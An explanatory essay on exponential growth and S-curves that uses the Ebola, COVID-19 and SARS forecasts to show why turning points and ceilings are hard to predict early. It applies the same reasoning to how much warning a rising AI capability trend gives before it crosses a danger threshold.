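# Recognising a gradual AI trend as alarming before it becomes acute, and how S-curves mislead about urgency

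## What are exponential growth, S-curves and turning points?

Many quantities, such as the cumulative number of cases in an epidemic, grow slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. In March 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea, with 49 cases. The cumulative count for West Africa had reached 309 by late May, 3,664 by the end of August and 17,110 by the end of November, and then the rise slowed. *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives a total of 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths. WHO thought these official counts missed many cases.

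Plotted over time, the count forms an S-curve (or sigmoid), which rises faster and faster, then more and more slowly, towards a ceiling. In late May the count was about 1% of its final value. *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* gives 8 August as the date WHO declared an international emergency. By then the count was near 1,800, roughly 6% of its final value.

A curve like this raises two questions. Could anyone have recognised the trend as alarming in May, when a few hundred cases had been recorded and there was still time to respond? And since every epidemic eventually slows down, was the expectation that the curve would flatten a reason to wait? People now ask the same questions about artificial intelligence (AI), where measures of capability have risen for years and nobody knows when, or at what level, they will stop rising.

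### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. Strang and Herman, in *The Logistic Equation*, a chapter section of a calculus textbook, describe this as a rate of increase proportional to the current level. In symbols:

y′ = ky

Here y is the level, y′ is the amount by which it rises per unit of time, and k is the growth rate. The solution is y(t) = y(0)e^(kt), where e is the constant 2.718…

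Because the percentage stays the same, the quantity doubles at regular intervals. The length of that interval is the doubling time, and it equals ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 divided by k. The textbook's example is a deer herd with plenty of food and no hunters, which doubles every three years. That gives k = 0.2311, or about 23% a year. (This is a continuous rate, which compounds at every instant. Over a full year the herd grows by 26%.)

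Something that grows by a constant percentage increases by a larger amount each time. If it starts at 100 and doubles every month, it adds 100 in the first month, 200 in the second and 51,200 in the tenth. Each month adds as much as the total at the end of the previous month, a pattern people tend to miss when they rely on intuition.

The Ebola count came close to this pattern for a while. Between 27 May and 28 September 2014 it rose from 309 to 7,169, doubling about every 27 days on average. The rate varied widely between countries. *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats* gives doubling times, at the epidemic's peak, of 15 to 20 days in Liberia and 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone and Guinea. The rate also changed over time. In April and May, when nearly all cases were in Guinea, the count took about 46 days to double, then grew faster as the disease took hold in Liberia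 and Sierra Leone. So a doubling time describes a particular stretch of data, and it can shorten as well as lengthen.

After September it lengthened. The next doubling, from 7,169 to about 14,300, took some six weeks. The one after that never quite finished.

### The logistic curve

Exponential growth in the physical world runs into limits sooner or later. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe the typical S-curve as the product of a self-reinforcing process that weakens beyond a certain point. In an epidemic, for example, infected people infect others until few susceptible people remain or people change their behaviour. Similarly, buyers of a new product persuade their neighbours to buy it until most of them own one.

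The standard version is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst worked out in the 1830s and 1840s as a model of population growth. Its equation adds one factor to the exponential:

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Sandberg and colleagues call the factor in brackets the damping term. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and the growth is almost exponential. As y nears L, the bracket shrinks towards 0 and growth dies away. The solution is:

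y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Three numbers fix the whole curve:

- k, the growth rate, is the percentage growth at the very start, before the damping has any noticeable effect.
- L, the ceiling (asymptote), is the level that the curve approaches and does not exceed.
- t₀, the turning point (inflection point), is the moment at which the curve rises fastest. After it, each step is smaller than the last. On a logistic curve the turning point comes when the level is exactly half the ceiling.

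Strang and Herman model Kentucky's deer herd, starting with 900,000 deer in 2004 and a ceiling of 1,072,764. The herd is then at 84% of its ceiling, so the bracket equals 0.16, which cuts growth from 23% a year to less than 4%. After three years, the model gives 978,830 deer, compared with 1.8 million under plain exponential growth. The ceiling is given to seven digits but is only a rough estimate. It is the state's area multiplied by the average deer density of 32 counties, on the assumption that the land could support no more deer than that.

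The table follows a logistic curve from its bottom to its top, and all the values come from the equation. The time column is in units of the curve's initial doubling time.

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Percentage growth, as a share of its initial value | Absolute rise per unit of time, as a share of its maximum | Time before (−) or after (+) the turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 4% | −6.6 |
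| 10% | 90% | 36% | −3.2 |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | −1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | +1.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 36% | +3.2 |
| 99% | 1% | 4% | +6.6 |

The second column falls in a straight line as the level rises. At 10% of the ceiling, percentage growth is still 90% of its initial value. A trend that began at 10% a month would then be growing at 9% a month, and ordinary noise in the data can easily hide that difference. At the turning point, percentage growth has halved, but the absolute rise is at its fastest and half the total gain is still to come.

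This is why the phrase "growth is slowing" can mislead. Until the turning point, the percentage growth rate falls every month, but each month still brings more new cases than the last.

The time column shows how quickly the curve passes through its middle. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes a little over six initial doubling times, less than going from 1% to 50%. Strang and Herman also derive a formula for the wait until the turning point, (1/k) × ln((L − y)/y), where y is today's level. For a deer herd at 10% of its ceiling, it gives nine and a half years. The turning point is hard to predict early in a trend because the formula requires the ceiling, L, which is usually unknown then.

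Not every S-curve is logistic. The logistic curve is symmetric, so its second half is its first half rotated 180 degrees about the turning point. The Gompertz curve, which the textbook publisher OpenStax presents as a model of tumour growth, turns earlier, at about 37% of its ceiling, so most of its rise comes after the turning point. *Sigmoids behaving badly* defines an S-curve more broadly, as any curve that climbs from near zero towards a limit, with a single moment of fastest rise in between.

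Sometimes people's actions set the ceiling of an S-curve. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa levelled off at 28,616 cases, although there were still people left to infect. In *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of CDC's work by two of its senior officials, Frieden and Damon (2015) credit clinicians and public health staff with breaking the exponential growth. In CDC's model of the epidemic, the tipping point came when more than 70% of patients were in effective isolation and the dead received safe burials, after which case numbers would level off and decline. Anyone who predicted in the summer of 2014 that the curve would flatten would have been right, but on their account it flattened in large part because other people worked to stop the spread instead of waiting for it to slow.

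### Linear and logarithmic axes

A chart of growth can have either of two vertical axes, and the choice decides which features of the curve are visible.

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. If a chart of the Ebola count is ten centimetres tall, the 309 cases of late May sit one millimetre above the bottom, and the count on the day of WHO's emergency declaration sits at about six millimetres. The early phase looks flat, although cases were multiplying.

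On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line because each doubling adds the same height. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upwards, the percentage growth rate is increasing, as it did for Ebola in June 2014.

On a logarithmic axis, a curve's slope is its percentage growth rate. For a logistic curve that slope is k(1 − y/L), which falls continuously. The curve therefore bends downwards throughout, though very slightly at first. The turning point is visible only on a linear axis, as the place where the curve stops bending upwards and begins to bend downwards.

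Both kinds of chart can therefore mislead about where a trend stands. A curve on a logarithmic chart can bend downward before the turning point, while the absolute steps are still getting bigger. In October 2014 the percentage growth of the Ebola count was already well below its September pace, but the recorded additions rose to their highest, about 220 cases a day in the second half of the month. Late reports and revisions probably account for some of that jump. The count was then near 13,000, not far short of half its final level, which is roughly where a logistic curve would turn. A line that looks straight on a logarithmic chart may also be the early part of an S-curve. At 1% of the ceiling, an S-curve's slope on that chart is only 1% below its initial value, which is too small a change to see.

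### When a trend becomes acute

A curve's steepness matters less than where harm begins and how long prevention takes. The danger threshold is the level of a measure at which serious harm becomes possible. In an epidemic, it could be the point at which patients outnumber available beds. West Africa passed a limit of this kind. Frieden and Damon report that health care systems there had become largely non-functional at the peak in autumn 2014.

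The response time is the time from the decision to act until the action takes effect, and it can be long even when everyone agrees on what to do. One scenario in CDC's model begins on 23 September 2014 with 10% of patients in Ebola treatment units. The share rises to 13% over the first 30 days, then to 25% in October, 40% in November and 70% on 22 December, three months after the start. Frieden and Damon report that each month of delay in starting this scale-up roughly tripled the number of cases at the modelled peak. Tripling in a month equals doubling every 19 days, which is within the range observed in Liberia, so the effect of delay was about what exponential growth alone would produce. Frieden and Damon were CDC officials judging their own agency's model, but its projection for Liberia with prompt intervention came close to the number of cases that followed.

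A trend is acute if it has crossed the danger threshold, or will cross it before a response can take effect. Whether a trend is acute therefore depends on the response time as well as the curve. A count that doubles every month and stands at a quarter of the threshold will cross it in two months. If the response needs three months, as in CDC's scenario, the trend is already acute, even though the count is only a quarter of the way to the threshold. If the response needs two weeks, there is time to watch a little longer. Recognising a gradual trend in time means recognising it before it becomes acute, and it can become acute while the curve still looks flat on a linear chart.

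How much time people have to respond also depends on which measure they watch. Leading measures change before the harm they are meant to track, while lagging measures change only after it, when part of the response time has already passed. An epidemic's official death toll is a lagging measure because it rises only after people have died and someone has reported the deaths. The share of patients in effective isolation is a leading measure. When it is low, more infections and deaths will follow, and in CDC's model it had to rise before case numbers could fall.

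### Two measures of AI capability

The AI evaluation organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled human needs to do the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the estimates are based on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and indicate how difficult a task an AI can manage, not how long it can work on its own.

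The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standardised tests of AI models, into a single score per model. Epoch AI notes that single benchmarks tend to reach their ceilings within one to three years, so the index is meant to allow comparisons of models across years. The score has no natural unit, and Epoch AI describes it as "an abstract number" by itself.

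## Why is the turning point so hard to see in advance?

The time until the turning point depends on the ceiling, and early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues trace this to the damping term, which slows growth as it approaches the ceiling. A few early readings are enough for a fair estimate of the growth rate, k, but the ceiling, L, affects those readings only through the damping, which is still tiny. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, and a forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from that difference.

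### Two curves that start alike

Take two logistic curves that both start at 1 with k = 1. One has a ceiling of 100, the other a ceiling of 1,000. The logistic equation gives these values, with a pure exponential for comparison:

| Time | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Pure exponential | Gap between the two S-curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 2% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 6% |
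| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 | 17% |
| 4 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 46% |
| 5 | 60.0 | 129.3 | 148.4 | 116% |

The curve with the ceiling of 100 turns at time 4.6, and the curve with the ceiling of 1,000 turns at 6.9.

If each reading can be off by up to 10%, a true value of 6.9 at time 2 could be measured as anything from 6.3 to 7.6, and a true value of 7.3 as anything from 6.6 to 8.1. Most readings in those ranges fit both curves, although one curve's ceiling is ten times the other's. At time 4 the ranges no longer overlap, but by then the lower curve is only 0.6 time units from its turning point, less than one doubling time at its original pace.

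Even this comparison understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the starting level and growth rate are known exactly. In practice, people estimate them from the same noisy readings, so a slower curve with a high ceiling can look like a faster one with a low ceiling. For example, a logistic curve that starts at 1.1, with k = 0.89 and a ceiling of 1,000, stays within 10% of the ceiling-100 curve up to time 4, but turns at 7.7 instead of 4.6.

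The online essay *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, which grew into the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, acknowledges that enough data points would eventually separate the curves if their errors were independent. But errors in real counts are often correlated. If laboratories run short of tests as cases mount, the recorded count bends downwards while the epidemic carries on as before, and more readings from the same laboratories do not remove the error.

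Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem, in *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, added very small random errors to a logistic curve and fitted a new logistic curve to the early part. They repeated this 10,000 times to see where the estimated turning points fell. They call the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny changes in the input produce large changes in the answer. A curve that closely fits the data up to today can therefore still give an inaccurate forecast.

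Another way to see the difficulty is to ask how far the readings would move if k or L were slightly different. Citing an analysis by Aidan Daly and co-workers, Sandberg and colleagues report that early readings are sensitive to k and barely sensitive to L, and that this reverses as the curve passes its turning point. On the ceiling-100 curve, the numbers work out as follows:

| Time | Change in the reading if k is 10% higher | Change in the reading if the ceiling is 10% higher |
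|---|---|---|
| 2 | +20% | +0.5% |
| 4.6 (turning point) | +23% | +5% |
| 7 | +4% | +9% |
| 9 | +0.7% | +10% |

In this example, the readings gradually become less sensitive to k and more sensitive to the ceiling, but they don't respond strongly to the ceiling until somewhat after the turning point. At time 2, with 10% noise, a forecaster has some chance of noticing that an estimate of k is 10% too low, but no real chance of noticing the same error in the ceiling.

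Sandberg and colleagues also mapped how well different combinations of ceiling and turning point fitted a slightly noisy S-curve as data arrived. At first, a vast range of combinations fitted equally well. Later the good fits narrowed to a band, but no combination within it was clearly best. The true combination stood out only once enough of the curve was visible.

### When even perfect data are not enough

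In the example above, noise hides a real difference in the data, a problem called weak identifiability. Without noise, three readings would determine k, L and t₀ exactly, because a logistic curve has only three unknowns. Noise-free data are also enough to determine the final size for some more flexible curves. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* shows this algebraically for a generalised logistic model, using perfect data on new cases.

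All of this assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right kind of curve. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which perfect data do not help either. They replace the logistic damping term, 1 − y/L, with this one:

min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

The expression takes the smaller of the two values. Below half the ceiling, that is always 1, so there is no damping and growth is purely exponential. Above half the ceiling, damping slows growth until it stops at L. With ceilings of 100 and 1,000, the same start and the same k, the two curves are identical until they reach 50 at time 3.9, which is when the curve with the lower ceiling turns. No measurement before then, however precise or frequent, could tell the two apart, so the curves are strictly unidentifiable from early data.

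Sandberg and colleagues call functions with sudden-onset damping crude approximations to many actual cases, and they show how something similar can arise from ordinary causes. They simulated two contagions in a population with a small group (10% of the people) and a large one (90%). In one simulation, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group were immune, and everyone had an incubation period of one day. The other had different levels of immunity and an incubation period of up to ten days. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. A forecaster with only those 18 days of data should have made the same forecast for both, and would have been badly wrong about at least one.

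The spread of technology could work the same way. If early buyers differ from the later majority, early sales give no indication of how many others will buy.

When the data can't show which S-curve is right, a forecast made with a logistic curve depends on the choice of curve. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (2020) compared several S-curves on outbreaks in China. In all nine cases, the logistic curve underestimated the final number of infections and the Gompertz curve overestimated it. These errors fit the shapes of the two curves. At the turning point, a logistic curve has half its rise left and a Gompertz curve has about 63% left, so the two can match up to that point and still predict different ceilings.

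### Why fitted curves keep turning "now"

Early forecasts of the turning point tend to place it too soon, rather than scattering widely in both directions as they would if early data were simply uninformative. To fit an S-curve, a program searches for the values of k, L and t₀ that bring the curve as close as possible to the readings so far. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an outbreak and refitted the curve as new cases came in. The estimated turning point kept moving later along with the date of the forecast, until the real one arrived at about time 20. Anyone relying on these fits would have repeatedly expected an imminent slowdown.

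The estimated ceiling is similarly biased towards twice the current level. On a logistic curve these are the same mistake, since the turning point lies at half the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues grant that twice the current level is, in a sense, a reasonable guess for someone who knows only that the ceiling is higher. But they point out that an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or top. A logistic curve takes 13.3 initial doubling times to climb from 1% to 99% of its ceiling, but only 3.2 to climb from 25% to 75%. So the fits keep placing the present near the middle of the curve, which passes most quickly.

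They advise treating a ceiling estimated before the turn as a lower bound, because they have regularly seen true ceilings far above twice the current level. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* reports a similar result for simulated tumours, where 22 evenly spaced measurements from the first five days of growth established only that the tumours' maximum size must exceed the sizes already observed.

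The advice has an exception when damping sets in strongly at low levels, because the estimate may then be too high rather than too low. A forecaster needs some knowledge of the process to tell which case applies. An estimated date for the turn is even less useful as a lower bound, since a forecaster can conclude from it only that the turn may not have happened yet.

### Forecasts of COVID-19

COVID-19 forecasting ran into these problems. In *Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19 with Logistic Model and Machine Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used data up to mid-June 2020, when more than 8 million people had been infected worldwide, to forecast a peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021, according to Sandberg and colleagues, the real number was already at least ten times as high.

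A logistic curve turns at half its ceiling. The forecast's ceiling was 14.12 million infections, and the world had already passed half of that, 7.06 million, when the forecast was made. The late-October "peak" therefore probably meant the end of the rise rather than the day with the most new cases. If so, the forecast placed the turning point slightly in the past.

The best-known American forecast also began as a curve fit. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, modelled cumulative deaths as an S-curve, which meant that daily deaths followed a symmetric bell curve. According to the International Institute of Forecasters (2020), three numbers determined each location's curve: its level, the timing of its peak and its trajectory. At the end of March, the model predicted that national daily deaths would peak at 2,271 on 15 April, as Nautilus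 reported in *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020).

The forecast total then changed substantially over two months. IHME's first projection, on 26 March, was about 81,000 US deaths through August, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000, according to its *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020). By 9 April the central figure had fallen to about 60,400, according to Live Science's *Why a highly-cited coronavirus model now projects thousands fewer US deaths*. In early May IHME nearly doubled its then-current estimate to 134,475, as Dyer reported in *Covid-19*, a news article in the medical journal *BMJ*. By 20 May the estimate was 143,357.

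IHME attributes the increase mainly to politics and behaviour. The first model assumed that every state would keep strict social distancing until at least the end of May, and many did not. IHME also notes that the model was meant to forecast when hospitals would be under most strain, and its original range included the later, higher figure.

That explanation cannot account for all the errors, however, because some occurred in March, before states reopened in May. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, checked the model's next-day forecasts from 30 March to 2 April. About 5% of states should have fallen outside the model's 95% intervals, but between 51% and 76% did. During April far more states fell inside the intervals, but largely because IHME had widened them, and the central estimates did not improve. After a major revision in early May narrowed the intervals again,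 the share of states inside them dropped to 23% on one day.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, looked for a reason that would apply to any such model. They added lockdowns to a standard epidemic model, with one rate, q, at which people enter confinement and another, p, at which they leave it. If each case infects R₀ people before the lockdown, the number eventually falls to:

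R₀ × p/(p + q)

If the result is below 1, the epidemic shrinks. If it is above 1, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again, with a longer doubling time. The curve of infections bends downwards in both cases, so a bend during the transition does not prove that a peak is coming.

A model fitted to Spain's COVID-19 data up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into a strict lockdown, matched the past data well but could not determine whether the epidemic would peak. It gave a 26% chance that active cases would peak under the existing measures and a 74% chance that the lockdown would only slow their growth. Its 95% range of forecasts ran from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth.

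The number of active cases did peak, around 18 April. That does not refute the 26% forecast, which was based on the original lockdown continuing. The government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the last data point, so nobody observed what would have happened without the change. Castro and colleagues think the tighter measures may have played an important role.

Better data would have helped less than one might expect. In the preprint of the same work, *Predictability* (2020), the team used their own model to generate complete, noise-free case data in which the lockdown fails to stop the epidemic. Fits to the growth phase still gave a wide range of possible outcomes, including a 3% chance that the lockdown succeeds. Adding more days of data did not always reduce the uncertainty. According to the abstract, no one can precisely forecast an epidemic's turning point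 while the epidemic is still spreading.

Some features of an outbreak are easier to estimate than others. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) measured how much a forecaster can expect to learn from each additional day of data. In their main simulated outbreak, after five days of observation, the true growth rate seemed over 25 times more probable than it had beforehand. Cases initially doubled every 1.3 days, so five days was about four doublings. The timing and height of the peak took longer to estimate, becoming much clearer by the time the outbreak peaked. The final size often remained uncertain even then.

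Those results assume little noise and a forecaster who already has the right model. Case and colleagues also found that milder outbreaks were generally harder to learn about, even though they offered more days of data before the peak, because each day of a slow outbreak contains less information. The extra time a gradual trend gives observers therefore does not make its turning point correspondingly easier to predict.

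A turning point takes time to recognise even after it has happened. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reconstructed the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto day by day and found that its three turning points, one of them a renewed acceleration, became detectable 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. The last turning point came on 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the fitted curve predicted a final count of 223 cases for that phase. Four days later it predicted 271, and in early June the prediction settled near 249.

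Some forecasts do get the turning point right. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports that a forecast finished on 10 April 2022, during an exceptionally strict lockdown, matched the turning point that came three days later. But fitted curves tend to place the turn close to the forecast date, so some will be right when it really is close. A single success therefore cannot show that a method would have avoided false alarms earlier.

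### What helps, and how much

Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge from outside the data, above all about the mechanism behind the curve. They tested how much such knowledge helps on a logistic curve with a growth rate k of 1, a ceiling of 1 and its turning point at time 0. In each of 500 trials, they took five readings, at times −5 to −1, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and estimated the ceiling. The estimates averaged 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04, much closer to the true value, when k was known.

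The improvement is smaller than it looks. The method started from the assumption that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The middle of that range is 1, the correct answer, so a forecaster who ignored the data would have been right on average. That range excluded the large errors that do the most damage, such as a true ceiling ten times the estimate. The estimates also varied more when k was known (a standard deviation of 0.19) than when it was unknown (0.14). If those figures describe the spread between runs, the typical error of a single estimate was about the same in both versions, at just under 0.2. The first three of the five readings were smaller than the noise, which may explain why knowing k did not help more.

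Knowing what will eventually slow a process can be more useful than knowing how fast it grows. In Brazil's Zika outbreak of 2015 and 2016, case counts alone did not reveal the turning point in advance. But mosquitoes carry Zika, and their numbers fall to a low level from May each year. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* used this to argue that the turning point would probably come before May 2016. With the turning point fixed near its real date, the estimated final size of the outbreak was close to the estimate from the full data. This works because mosquito seasons recur, whereas a new disease, or any process without a precedent, has no known schedule to rely on.

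Small errors about the mechanism can also lead to very large errors in the forecast. In an idealised epidemic model from the Santa Fe Institute, countermeasures reduce the reproductive number (the number of people each case infects) by an average factor of 0.95. Changing that factor to 0.975 roughly doubles the length of the epidemic but typically makes it 3,000 times larger. The model is deliberately oversimplified, but it shows how a forecaster could understand the mechanism, estimate its strength to within a few per cent, and still have little idea of the final size.

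Knowing that an S-curve is symmetric also helps. If the second half mirrors the first, the data up to the turning point determine the rest, including the ceiling. This only works once the turn has passed, so it can help to forecast how a trend will level off but not when it will start to do so. Symmetry is also easy to assume without good reason. IHME's bell curve was symmetric by design, but IHME later reported that real death rates were showing flatter and longer peaks.

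The most useful thing to know in advance is the ceiling. Suppose a forecaster knows that a curve starting at 1 with growth rate k = 1 will stop at 100. It turns at time 4.6 if the damping is logistic, and at 3.9 if the damping sets in abruptly at half the ceiling. The forecaster still doesn't know the shape of the damping, but the difference between these two shapes moves the turn by only about one initial doubling time. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends a method along these lines, in which the forecaster draws the pure exponential up to the known ceiling and then estimates how far the real turn will lag behind it.

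An estimate of such a ceiling has to come from something other than the curve. For an epidemic, the population sets an upper limit, but the true ceiling may be far lower, as it was for Ebola in West Africa. Theory gives a tighter limit: if people mix at random, an epidemic stops growing once a share of 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected. Even under that assumption, which real populations don't meet, an early estimate of R₀ between 1.5 and 3 would put the ceiling anywhere from a third to two thirds of the population.

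Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb from early COVID-19 research that forecasts become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. They trust it only when independent evidence establishes the ceiling, because the work that proposed the rule had greatly underestimated the ceilings. Even when the ceiling is known for certain, the rule gives little warning, because a logistic curve reaches a third of its ceiling exactly one initial doubling time before the turning point.

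## How much time does an S-shaped trend leave?

A rising curve can cross the danger threshold before it flattens. Ebola had overwhelmed West Africa's health systems well before the case count levelled off. Warnings about a rising curve can therefore be urgent even if the common reply, that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, is nearly true (some growth ends in a collapse instead).

An S-shaped trend is reassuring only if its ceiling lies below the danger threshold, or if the flattening delays the crossing by longer than a response takes to work. In the second case, people could wait until the day an exponential trend would have crossed the threshold, and a response begun that day would still take effect in time.

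The online essay *exponential ai takeoff is a myth* leaves out this premise. It attributes AI's growth to increasing processing power, and argues that AI will not grow fast beyond the level of the human brain because Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is slowing. This improves on the bare slogan by naming a mechanism. But the essay doesn't estimate when AI will match the brain's processing power, and serious harm might become possible at or below that level. The slowdown it cites is also modest. A former Intel chief executive said in 2015 that the doubling time had lengthened from two years to about two and a half, which would stretch a sixteenfold rise from eight years to ten.

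### Ceiling against threshold

Suppose a measure stands at 1 today, the danger threshold is 16, and the measure doubles every four months at first. If the growth is exponential, it takes four doublings, or 16 months, to reach the threshold. On a logistic curve with the same initial growth rate, the crossing comes at:

t = D × log₂(H(L − 1)/(L − H))

D is the initial doubling time, H is the threshold and L is the ceiling. The table also shows the latest date for starting a 12-month response.

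| Ceiling | Level at month 4 | Crosses the threshold at month | Latest start at month | Level at the latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 2.00 | 16 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 160 | 1.99 | 16.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 1.94 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 1.88 | never | – | – |
| 12 | 1.85 | never | – | – |

A ceiling at ten times the threshold delays the crossing by less than three weeks, and a ceiling at twice the threshold delays it by just under four months. A delay of a full 12 months requires a ceiling of about 18.1 or lower, no more than 13% above the threshold. So anyone who relies on the flattening is specifically claiming that the ceiling lies below the danger threshold or only just above it.

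Early data can't show whether that claim is true. Under the exponential forecast, there is no time left to wait by month 4, but the readings on all six curves are then still between 1.85 and 2.00. Measurement errors of 10% would hide the difference between a curve that crosses the threshold within a year and one that never does.

Waiting for the turning point doesn't help much either. With a ceiling of 32, the curve turns at 16, so it starts to slow just as it crosses the threshold. With a ceiling of 20, it turns eight months before the crossing, which is too late for a 12-month response even if everyone recognises the turn that day. With a ceiling of 160, it turns about a year after the crossing.

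The growth rate can matter more than the ceiling. If the doubling time is three months rather than four, the exponential crosses the threshold after 12 months instead of 16. Those four lost months are slightly more than the delay from a ceiling at twice the threshold. With a four-month doubling time, a threshold ten times higher would delay the exponential's crossing by 13 months. Early data cannot be used to determine where harm begins.

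These numbers also bear on a recurring online argument about how to model growth. One side says exponentials are wrong in principle because no growth lasts forever, and wants forecasters to say where they expect it to end, or at least give a range. The other side uses an exponential as a local approximation, much as people assume constant gravity when working out where a baseball will land, and objects that fitting an S-curve mostly adds a guess about how growth will slow. In the example, the approximation is excellent when the ceiling is 160 but poor when it is 20, missing the crossing by nine months. The first side still has a point about charts, because drawing an exponential without stated limits encourages people to read it far beyond the range where anyone has reason to trust it.

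### The latest moment to act

Under exponential growth, the level at which action must start follows directly from the doubling time. The measure reaches the threshold H at the crossing. One doubling time earlier it stood at half of H, two doubling times earlier at a quarter, and so on. If the response time is R, the latest starting level is therefore:

H × 2^(−R/D)

If a response takes 12 months and the trend doubles every four months, the response has to start three doublings before the trend crosses the threshold, when it is at one eighth of that level. A 24-month response has to start at one sixty-fourth. In West Africa, Ebola cases doubled about every 27 days and the planned scale-up of isolation took three months, so the response would have had to start at about a tenth of the threshold.

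Confirming the trend adds to this time. If people want another four months of data before they decide, they have to start watching when the trend is at one sixteenth of the threshold to be ready at one eighth.

For a logistic curve, the latest starting level, as a share of the threshold, is:

1/(s + 2^(R/D) × (1 − s))

Here s is the threshold divided by the ceiling. When the ceiling is very high, s is close to 0 and the formula reduces to the exponential rule. When the ceiling is twice the threshold, a response that takes 12 months can start as late as 22% of the threshold, instead of 12.5%.

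Following the exponential rule therefore means acting earlier than necessary if growth slows, and too late if growth speeds up, as it did for Ebola in June 2014. Whether starting early is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do.

### When one S-curve follows another

A trend can continue past the ceiling of any one technology. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years, and each follows a logistic curve with a ceiling ten times as high as the last. After ten years, each curve's place in the series is taken by one ten times as large, so the total also grows tenfold per decade, doubling about every three years. On a logarithmic axis, the total fluctuates around a straight line, even though each technology follows an S-curve. A forecaster could predict the current technology's ceiling exactly and still be wrong about the total by a factor of ten a decade later.

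The total keeps growing only while successor technologies keep arriving, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they will arrive on time. If the next one is late, the total goes flat until it comes, and if it never comes, the total stays near the last ceiling.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses the air speed record as an example. As he understands it, three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, raised the record. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop anything faster, so the record still stands.

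The air speed record flattened at roughly three times the speed of sound. If the danger had begun at the speed of sound, the plateau would have come too late to prevent it. On Alexander's account, the final limit also depended partly on what anyone was willing to pay for, so engineering knowledge alone may not be enough to forecast a ceiling.

Alexander applies the idea of successive technologies to AI in a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He argues that new paradigms have let AI developers keep scaling up after an older approach stopped improving with scale. As long as large language models still improve with scale, the leading developers have little reason to bet on anything else. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while developers try the proposals they already have, before growth resumes where it left off.

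### Predicting a trend's future from its age

Alexander's first post responds to people who use the S-curve slogan to dismiss forecasts of AI progress. He collects forecasts that predicted a flattening too early, including forecasts of solar power and a Wharton team's model of AI capabilities. The United Nations also repeatedly projected that countries' falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. Alexander allows that South Korea's rate may finally have flattened last year. Because he chose the most striking cases, his examples show that forecasters make this mistake, but not how often.

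Like Sandberg and colleagues, Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. AI forecasters understand only part of the process behind AI progress. They know what data centres cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data or why more computing power produces better models.

When we truly don't know how long a process will last, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that it will continue for about as long as it already has. He gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if the sign reads 100,000 years, but quite likely if it reads ten minutes.

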